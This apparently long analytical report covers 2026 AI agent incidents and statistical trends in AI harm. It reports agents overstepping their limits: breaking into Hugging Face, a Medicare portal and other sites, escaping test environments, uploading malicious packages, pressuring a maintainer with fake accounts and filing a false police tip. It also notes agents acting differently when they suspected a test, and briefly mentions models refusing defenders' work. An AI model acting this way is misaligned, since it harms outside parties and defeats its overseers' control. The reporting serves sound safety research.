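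OpenAI used 3 million hours of processing time on AI chips to investigate. Experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget, in which case the harm was delayed research. The company also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

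Even the top of that range is less than the $25 million that fraudsters took from Arup, but the range excludes the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up, in which staff rebuilt servers and replaced passwords. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to strengthen cyber defence among the platform's users, but that figure does not measure Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

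### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through security software that uses a language model to sort alerts. On July 16, the company announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. To analyse the attack, it tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

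After the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was among those affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had broken into its research systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

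OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for the tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version of this software on the records, it found that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

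### The Australian government sites

The intrusion led OpenAI to review billions of older test and training runs, some of which had also affected real organisations. In June 2026, an agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails released in parliament.

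The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. An agent with the same access and a different task might have altered or deleted the statistics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

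OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia until September 10, 84 days after it happened. It emailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Her sources defined an incident as a model taking steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard or trying to leave a test environment. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

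The count therefore can't be compared with a count of accidents. It also depends heavily on how many times agents are run. Anthropic reported that in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible to solve from inside the test environment, its Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave that environment in 1.5 percent of runs. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 incidents, even if no agent ever reached a real system.

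Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asked about the incidents that the word "most" leaves out, a few of which are public. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, which harmed those users' privacy. They also tried and failed to get into the websites of several US agencies, including the Census Bureau.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classes the failed attempts on US agencies as an incident because it counts the attempts themselves as a harm. Under the OECD's definitions, "hazard" seems the better label, unless the attempts disrupted the sites. Another entry describes an OpenAI model that spread self-replicating code and disrupted services. This could be one of the more serious cases, but the entry, which software wrote from news articles, doesn't identify a victim or the extent of the damage.

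### Anthropic's agents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion and found four incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Four in 481 million may understate the risk, because the first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, and the other agents probably had no chance to attack anyone.

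All four incidents happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code, and could have harmed anyone who installed the package.

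In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, but the code could have spread to everyone who used the project if the maintainer had accepted it.

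Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder behaviour by agents that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

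One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and left the name and contact fields blank. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

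### Why the damage was small

The agents' narrow aims were probably the main limit on the damage. At Hugging Face, they were looking for test answers and had no use for customers' files. Whenever an agent ran a destructive command on Hugging Face's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulated the result. Some agents refused to take part, and a few even tried to stop others from transferring private data. Anthropic likewise found that its models never strayed from their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done.

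Giving an agent a narrow aim does not fully prevent harm. OpenAI found that some agents at Hugging Face stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The model that attacked the software maintainer did have a narrow aim, as it was trying to finish its exercise.

Detection helped less than the Hugging Face case suggests.

| Event in 2026 | When the agents acted | When the victim knew | Who noticed first |
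|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 9 to 13 | By July 16 | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | September 11 | OpenAI |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | October 7 | Anthropic |
| Incident with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | By September 9 | Anthropic |

Hugging Face staff removed the agents within days. In Australia and Philadelphia, the agents had finished long before anyone noticed, so detection came too late to limit the damage. Those episodes were short because the tasks were short. An agent that tried to keep its access to the Medicare portal would have had weeks to use it.

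Luck also helped limit the harm. The Medicare portal held statistics, and OpenAI's agents happened to look for answers at a company with a capable security team. A spam filter that wasn't designed to stop AI agents caught the Philadelphia tip.

### Near misses or faulty tests?

Some people see these events as near misses and expect larger ones to follow. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. The representatives who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act cited the intrusion as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Security experts told Forlini that such events are likely to continue and that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

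The best evidence for this view is that some agents continued after recognising a problem. At Hugging Face, one agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over similar doubts, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO". When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. The UK institute found much the same when it replayed its own test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in that replay, but they more often wrote that they were in a test, so they might behave differently outside one.

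Others blame the test set-ups. The hacking tests ran without the safeguards that protect released products, and Anthropic's four incidents also depended on a mistaken connection to the internet. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Mills reported that some OpenAI staff regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

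This explains the hacking tests fairly well, but not the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip. Those agents had ordinary tasks, although the one in Australia also lacked the usual safeguards. Even if the rate of attacks falls a hundredfold, the total can rise as usage grows. An agent that attacks an outside system once in every 1,000 tasks during tests would make 10 attacks in 10,000 tasks. If the finished product does so once in every 100,000 tasks, it would make 1,000 attacks in 100 million customer tasks. The true rate for customers is probably lower, because OpenAI measured the reduction on tasks that called for hacking, and most customers' tasks don't.

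The test set-ups can at least be fixed. Anthropic now uses a program that blocks agents' attempts to leave a test, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it tests its stronger models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took an average of about 80 of their 17,600 actions in that much time.

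## Have the worst cases become worse since 2010?

The largest known loss of money has grown, from $460 million at Knight Capital in 2012 to $6.34 billion at Binance in 2026, though nobody knows how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Whether the deadliest cases have become worse depends on how one classifies a plane crash in 2018 and a missile strike in 2026. The well-established case that affected the most people, Robodebt, ended in 2019. Reported incidents have more than doubled since 2023, but that is weak evidence about whether the worst incidents have become worse.

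### Record events

The table starts in 2010 and lists events that were larger than every earlier one on the same measure. The money figures are realised losses before any recovery, so they exclude the flash crash's paper loss of nearly $1 trillion.

| Measure | Event | Date | Size | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Tesla crash on Autopilot, Florida | May 2016 | 1 | Direct action |
| Deaths | Lion Air Flight 610 | October 2018 | 189 | Direct action, but borderline as AI |
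| Deaths* | Maven-assisted strike, Barisha, Syria | October 2019 | 2 | Assistance |
| Deaths* | Xiaomi SU7 crash, China | March 2025 | 3 | Disputed |
| Deaths* | Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | February 10, 2026 | 8 | Disputed |
| Deaths* | School in Minab, Iran | February 28, 2026 | 157 | Disputed |
| Money | Flash crash | May 2010 | Roughly $300–430 million | Direct action, cause debated |
| Money | Knight Capital | August 2012 | $460 million | Direct action |
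| Money | Binance | October 2026 | $6.34 billion | Assistance, on the victim's account |
| People | Michigan's MiDAS | From October 2013 | About 44,000 wrong findings | Direct action |
| People | Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | 433,000 | Direct action |
| People | Facebook in Myanmar | From August 2017 | Over 700,000 refugees | Disputed |
| People | Android earthquake alerts, Turkey | February 2023 | Millions not warned | Disputed |
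| People | Theft of Mexican taxpayer data | Reported February 2026 | At most 130 million | Disputed |

\* A record only if the Lion Air crash does not count.

If MCAS, the software behind the Lion Air crash, counts as AI, no later event has been as deadly. If it doesn't, the record death toll rose from 3 to 157 within a month in early 2026, but both of the cases that raised it are disputed. Some earlier cases are uncertain too. A 2022 crash in California also killed three people, and regulators suspected that driver assistance was on. In October 2023 an Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza killed at least 106 people, according to Human Rights Watch. Outsiders don't know whether software helped choose that building. If it did, the record jumped more than two years before Minab.

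The Lion Air crash is the deadliest case once the disputed ones are excluded. It is itself a borderline case, and excluding it leaves the killing of two farm workers in Barisha, where the evidence for Maven's role comes mainly from one journalist's book. A Patriot battery also killed two people when it shot down a British jet in 2003, so on this strict reading the worst case has not become deadlier.

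The increase in money lost is harder to dismiss. US prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2012, so Knight Capital's loss would be at least $640 million today, still about a tenth of the Binance theft. Zillow's loss of about $881 million in 2021 falls between them, but it built up over thousands of house purchases. However, only Binance has described how the thieves used its AI tool. If independent confirmation is required, Knight Capital's loss is still the largest from a single incident.

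Without disputed cases, the largest number of people affected falls from as many as 130 million to 433,000. Atherton lists reports that Google's phone alert system underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake is an unusual entry because the software is responsible only for the harm that a short warning would have prevented, which nobody has measured.

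Restricting the table to machine learning would remove the flash crash, Knight Capital, MiDAS, Robodebt and Lion Air, and all three series would then start near zero.

### The largest events and the legal thresholds

Several of these events exceed one of the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but the law also requires a frontier model to have contributed in particular ways.

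| Event | Large enough? | Other conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 2018 | Yes, 189 deaths | No, because no frontier model was involved |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes, 157 deaths | Probably not, because people reviewed the targets |
| Binance, 2026 | Yes, $6.34 billion | Probably not, because people directed the theft |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No, $4–15 million in known costs | Probably, because the models acted on their own and escaped control |

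SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so whether it covers Minab would also depend on whether the strike was lawful. None of the events large enough to meet the law's threshold were of a kind the law covers. One smaller event probably was, but its known cost was at most 1.5 percent of the threshold.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million. The known cost of the Hugging Face intrusion and the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are also below it. Knight Capital's loss is well above $100 million, but the bill covers only the most expensive AI systems. Nothing in the table comes close to the thresholds for a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts. The Binance theft is about 6 percent of the survey's $100 billion threshold, and the deaths in the Lion Air crash are about 0.02 percent of its threshold of one million deaths.

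### How the databases collect and grade cases

A table of records contains only a few events, so researchers looking for a trend usually use databases with many more. The three best-known sources work very differently.

Volunteers supply most of the AI Incident Database's material. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Human editors then look for distinct incidents in the submissions, and they had recorded 1,460.

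The OECD's monitor is largely automated. It takes groups of news articles about the same event from a news-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a month later can become a separate entry. By September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to grade the AI Incident Database's entries on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, and adds no cases of its own. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement score on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' later consensus at least as well as the experts had first agreed with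 each other. But if experts often disagree about how bad an incident was, any trend in average severity will be imprecise, whether experts or models do the grading.

### Why more incidents need not mean worse ones

The AI Incident Database's yearly count of incidents rose 56 percent, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) from Stanford University's research institute HAI. It rose another 55 percent to 362 in 2025, according to the institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count had stayed below 100 a year until 2022.

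There is no comparable total yet for 2026. Atherton reports 109 new entries from February to April and 148 from May to July. That is a pace of about 500 a year, but many entries concern earlier events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Totals for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

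The count also depends on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched through older local news.

Even a complete count would give every incident the same weight. The strike on the Minab school is one entry, as are the name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona and the chatbots that misidentified a photograph of the Minab victims' graves. Adding 100 more fake advertisements would raise the count by 100, even if there were no more deaths.

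The mix of cases has changed as well. MIT found that fraud made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. Comparing 2025 with 2015 therefore mostly means comparing fake videos with malfunctioning machines. TIME quotes Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, as saying that grouping such different technologies makes trends very hard to see.

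Duplicates are a particular problem in the OECD's monitor. The paper on the classification framework describes a search of the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, which returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025, so the apparent increase fell from about tenfold to threefold, based on only four cases. The OECD (2025) also notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, which suggests that part of the growth comes from journalists writing more about AI.

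### Cases the databases miss

The classification framework lists six steps that a case must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and tell others. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. Losses at each step multiply. If 80 percent of cases pass each one, about a quarter reach the database:

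0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26

If only half pass each step, fewer than 2 percent do.

Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can spread on social media within hours, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may never make the news, because none of those people knows why the bank refused them. Stanford HAI finds that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and highly visible incidents. Atherton searched news sources in the Balkans and found many cases the database had missed, so other regions probably have similar gaps.

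Diffuse harm is the largest omission. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 copy of the MIT tracker's data. The tracker had assigned 567 of its 1,498 incidents to malicious actors and only 24 to socioeconomic and environmental harm. These counts plausibly reflect what newspapers report, but they are a poor guide to what has hurt the most people, because diffuse harm can come from events that are not news, such as a single Robodebt letter.

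Companies and governments also withhold information. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. New laws may not give the public much more information. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's SB 53 has no public disclosure requirement either.

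These gaps matter less for the largest events, because a disaster that kills 100 people rarely goes unreported, but AI's part in it can stay hidden. The Pentagon's unpublished findings on Minab could change the table of records more than thousands of new database entries would.

### A test with vehicle crashes

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based data can be checked against mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 reports a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact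 proportion, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.2 at most.

After Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but news coverage surged and the database recorded more incidents.

Abraham and colleagues also examined severity in 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 had already been rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial. The researchers gave these levels weights of 1, 3 and 10. They set a weight of 50 for severe incidents, but there were none. The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend. The weighted total rose slightly, with a p-value of 0.078, meaning chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 8 percent of the time.

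That is weak evidence of worsening, and the ratings themselves are poor. They measure an incident's effect on national security, and none of the 75 incidents is rated severe, although the list includes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018. One of the three incidents rated "substantial" was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. Rating the two fatal crashes as severe would add much more weight to the first half of the period and probably flatten or reverse the upward trend.

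### Total harm and harm per use

The classification framework compares changes in exposure (use) and in harm per use between two periods. If both grow, the trend is "escalating". If use grows while harm per use falls, it is "mitigating", even if total harm rises. Two further categories cover cases in which use falls.

US crashes involving self-driving cars are a good example. The federal regulator recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90 percent. The researchers estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second:

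2024: 537 crashes ÷ 57 million miles ≈ 9.4 per million miles

2025: 1,021 crashes ÷ 187 million miles ≈ 5.5 per million miles

Crashes nearly doubled, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so crashes per mile fell by about 42 percent. The researchers put the probability that the trend was "mitigating" at 91 percent, after allowing for errors in both estimates.

The true fall may be smaller. The mileage for 2025 is extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and its assumed share of the industry. In mid-2025, the regulator also stopped requiring reports of some very minor crashes, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove no better.

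The same method gives a less certain result for chatbots, with only a 59 percent probability of "mitigating". US users had an estimated 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Inadequate replies rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. These figures assume that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents and adjusted for exposure using the popularity of open-source deepfake programs. Even after this adjustment, the level of incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Popularity among programmers is a rough measure of use, though, because many people make deepfakes with commercial apps.

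The method mostly fails for deliberate attacks because criminals don't report how often they try. The researchers could not classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams. This is a serious limitation because the largest loss in the table of records was a deliberate theft. The worst single event could also become worse even while the rate falls, for example if a faulty update went to a whole fleet of cars.

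### The labelling effect

The worst harm involving AI can grow even if AI doesn't make any harm worse. Once most criminals and armies use AI in almost everything they do, most of the largest crimes and military mistakes will involve it.

Suppose that thieves commit five large thefts every year, worth $100 million, $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $500 million. AI has no effect on the amounts. If each theft has a 10 percent chance of involving AI, the $500 million theft is the largest AI-involved one in 10 percent of years. The $400 million theft is the largest in 9 percent, when it involves AI and the bigger one does not, and so on. Counting years with no AI-involved theft as zero, the average for the largest is:

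500 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.081 + 200 × 0.0729 + 100 × 0.0656 ≈ $131 million

If the chance rises to 90 percent, the same calculation gives about $489 million. The figure for the worst AI-involved theft would then nearly quadruple, even though the thieves took the same amount.

Real attackers may already be close to that point. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey by Semperis, a security company, of 1,200 IT and security professionals. According to the survey, attackers had used AI against 84 percent of the ransomware victims surveyed. The true figure is uncertain because victims rarely see an attacker's tools and Semperis sells protection against such attacks.

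Broad definitions strengthen the effect. The OECD's monitor lists an attack on industrial control systems as an AI incident because the attackers used AI to create malicious code. The entry's machine-written explanation does not address whether they could have written the code without AI. The monitor also lists a case in which a face-search company left more than 9 million facial images open to the public. The company's product uses AI, but the exposure came from a configuration error that any firm could make.

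One way to detect the labelling effect is to compare AI-involved cases with similar events that had no known AI involvement.

| Type of harm | Largest AI-involved case | Larger case with no known AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken military strike | 157 deaths, Minab, 2026 (disputed) | More than 400 deaths, Baghdad shelter, 1991 |
| Cyberattack | $6.34 billion, Binance, 2026 | More than $10 billion, NotPetya, 2017 |
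| Theft of personal data | At most 130 million people, Mexico, 2026 (disputed) | About 190 million people, Change Healthcare, 2024 |

In each row, the AI-involved case is smaller. If relabelling were the only cause, we would expect AI-involved harms to approach the size of the older cases but not to exceed them. If an army repeated the Baghdad mistake today with AI-assisted targeting, it would more than double the record for mistaken strikes involving AI, but it would not set a record for mistaken strikes overall.

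Cryptocurrency theft is the exception. The Binance theft was more than four times as large as any earlier one, with or without AI, so a change in which thefts are labeled as AI-related can't explain the increase. But the largest thefts were growing before anyone linked them to AI, from about $530 million at the Japanese exchange Coincheck in 2018 to about $620 million at the gaming network Ronin in 2022 and $1.46 billion at Bybit in 2025. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare thieves who used it with similar thieves who didn't, but fewer thieves now work without it.

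## What can a short list of worst cases say about larger ones?

A short list of worst cases is a poor guide to larger ones. Financial losses set three records in the 17 years from 2010 to 2026, about as many as chance would produce with no trend. If losses have a heavy tail, wider use of AI can lead to a much larger worst case even if no system becomes more dangerous. A kind of disaster that did not happen in those years could still have a yearly chance of about one in six.

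### How many records chance produces

Suppose that nothing changed between 2010 and 2026 and that each year's largest loss was independent of the others. The first year sets a record automatically. The second year has a one in two chance of beating it, because either year is equally likely to have the larger loss. By the same reasoning, the third year has a one in three chance, and the nth year has a chance of 1/n. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, adds these chances to get the expected number of records:

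1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/17 ≈ 3.4

Only the order of the losses matters here, so the result is the same whether they are in thousands or billions of dollars. The actual number varies by chance, but it falls between two and five about 87 percent of the time.

Realised financial losses set records in 2010 (the flash crash), 2012 (Knight Capital) and 2026 (Binance). From 2016, the year of the first known Autopilot death, the yearly maximum for deaths set two records if the Lion Air crash counts as AI-involved and four if it doesn't. Chance alone would produce about three records in those 11 years, and none of these totals is evidence of a trend.

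The long wait between Knight Capital and Binance isn't remarkable either. Knight's loss came in the third year of the series, and the chance that no later year would beat it before the seventeenth is:

3/4 × 4/5 × ... × 15/16 = 3/16 ≈ 19%

The date of the latest record is slightly stronger evidence that something has changed. If there were no trend, the record would fall in the last of the 17 years only about 6 percent of the time. But people are more likely to ask whether things are getting worse just after a record, so this evidence is weak too.

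These calculations assume that the number of events per year stays the same. Krug also describes a model by the statistician Yang in which the number grows. If it doubles every year, the latest year always contains about half of all events so far and has about a one in two chance of setting a record. Seventeen years of doubling would produce about nine records. Only three financial losses set records, so the opportunities for a record loss have probably not doubled every year since 2010, when automated trading was already widespread.

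Yang developed the model to explain why athletes set so many Olympic records. He estimated that the population they came from grew by about 8 percent between one Games and the next, too slowly to explain the records. Later researchers therefore modelled athletes who improved over time. Records among AI-involved harms may likewise come from more attempts or from a change in what each attempt can do.

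### How the worst case grows with use

To estimate how much larger the worst case becomes as events multiply, one needs to know how common large events are compared with small ones. The Pareto distribution is the standard simple model of a heavy tail. It has a minimum size, m, and a tail exponent, a:

chance that an event is larger than x = (m / x)<sup>a</sup>

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Suppose the smallest loss that counts is $1 million. If a = 1, one loss in 10 exceeds $10 million and one in 100 exceeds $100 million. The share exceeding $100 million falls to one in 10,000 if a = 2 and rises to about one in 25 if a = 0.7.

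The formula also gives the typical size of the largest of n independent events. The largest is below x only if all n are, which has the probability:

[1 − (m / x)<sup>a</sup>]<sup>n</sup>

For large n, this is close to e<sup>−n(m/x)<sup>a</sup></sup>. Setting it equal to one half gives the median, the size that the largest event has an even chance of exceeding:

median largest ≈ m × (n / ln 2)<sup>1/a</sup>

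Here ln 2 is about 0.69. With a minimum loss of $1 million, the results are:

| Tail exponent | Median largest of 100 losses | Median largest of 1,000 losses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | $12 million | $38 million | About 3 times |
| a = 1 | $144 million | $1.4 billion | 10 times |
| a = 0.7 | $1.2 billion | $33 billion | About 27 times |

In every row, each single loss is exactly as dangerous as before. The only change is that there are ten times as many.

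The Binance theft was about 14 times as large as Knight Capital's loss. For the typical worst loss to grow that much, there would need to be six times as many events if a = 0.7, 14 times as many if a = 1, and about 190 times as many if a = 2. Growth in use could therefore explain the whole increase if the tail is heavy, but is unlikely to if the tail is light.

The exponent varies with the type of harm. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists estimates for a dozen quantities, including 119 wars from 1816 to 1980. The wars have an exponent of about 0.8 in the notation used here, measured by battle deaths relative to the population of the countries involved. Estimates for data breaches, measured by personal records exposed, are about 0.7 or lower. Fatal car crashes have a much lighter tail, so driving ten times as many miles barely changes the size of the worst crash unless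 a shared fault affects many cars at once.

A heavy tail also makes it hard to tell from the number of records whether events are getting larger. Suppose that a = 1 and typical losses grow in proportion to the number of years, making them 17 times as large in the seventeenth year as in the first. Krug's results imply that the chance of a record in a late year n would be only about 2/n, compared with 1/n if there were no trend. One extreme early loss can remain the record for years while typical losses grow. Three financial records in 17 years are therefore compatible with both no trend and a substantial worsening.

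### Why past averages are usually too low

Insurers and governments often start from the average of past losses. When losses are heavy-tailed, that average is usually too low, because much of the expected loss comes from events too rare to have happened yet.

Suppose an industry loses $1 million in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. Its expected yearly loss is:

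0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1 billion ≈ $11 million

There is an 84 percent chance that 17 years will pass without the large loss. The average yearly loss would then be $1 million, an eleventh of the true figure. If the large loss happens once, the average will be about $60 million, which is far too high. An industry has only one such history, and the average is right only across many of them.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for this in a study of 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 victims. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.67. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite expected size, but a war can't kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, which hardly changed the numbers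 for real wars. They fitted a heavy tail on the new scale and converted the result back.

For conflicts with death tolls equivalent to at least 145,000 in the 2015 population, the average in the data was 17.7 million deaths. The corrected estimate was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other cut-offs, it was 1.9 to 2.9 times the average. Randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts hardly changed the result. But the additional deaths come from hypothetical wars larger than any in the data, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve remaining accurate at those sizes.

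Cirillo and Taleb used the same data to dispute the "long peace", the claim that war has declined since 1945. Conflicts with at least 5 million victims were on average 93 years apart. If such wars happen at random at that rate, there is about a 52 percent chance of a 60-year gap, so such a gap is weak evidence of a decline. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years.

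The psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent defender of the view that violence has declined, had already replied to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism. His reply, *Fooled by Belligerence*, points out that his book discusses at length both the randomness of wars and the heavy tail of their sizes. A forum post, *No peace in our time?*, objects more specifically that as the world's population grows, the same level of violence per person should produce more wars above any fixed death toll, so a long gap becomes more surprising. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, adjusting for population reduces the average gap between wars with 10 million victims from 133 years to 52. The chance of 60 years without one then falls from 64 percent to 32 percent.

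Even 32 percent is far too high to establish a decline, and the post doesn't claim otherwise. But a few decades of relative peace do make a lower rate somewhat more probable. Cirillo therefore goes too far in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, where he writes that those decades mean "nothing statistically".

Two thousand years of data are not enough to settle whether large wars have become rarer. The AI record covers only 17 years, and the technology changed during that time, so it can't establish the average size of AI-involved disasters.

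### Too few losses to measure the tail

The exponent could in principle come from the losses themselves. The usual estimate divides the number of events by the sum of their logarithms:

a ≈ n / [ln(x<sub>1</sub> / m) + ln(x<sub>2</sub> / m) + ... + ln(x<sub>n</sub> / m)]

For example, the formula can be applied to six losses above $250 million in which automated systems played at least a suspected part: Drift ($285 million), KelpDAO (about $300 million), the flash crash (about $365 million, the middle of its range), Knight Capital ($460 million), Zillow ($881 million) and Binance ($6.34 billion). It gives an exponent of about 1.0 for all six and almost 2.0 without Binance. The Binance theft in October 2026 therefore changed the estimate from a moderate tail to a very heavy one.

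Even with Binance included, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.0. Ten times as many events would make the typical worst loss about three times as large at the upper end of that interval, and more than 400 times as large at the lower end. The true uncertainty is greater, because the list is incomplete and combines trading faults, bad house purchases and thefts, which may not follow the same distribution.

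*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a standard guide to these methods, advises caution with fewer than about 50 observations. In a small sample, a Pareto curve may seem to fit data that came from another distribution, and even when the Pareto curve is right, alternatives are hard to rule out. The estimate also depends on the minimum loss size chosen for the fit. If it is too low, ordinary small losses distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few observations remain.

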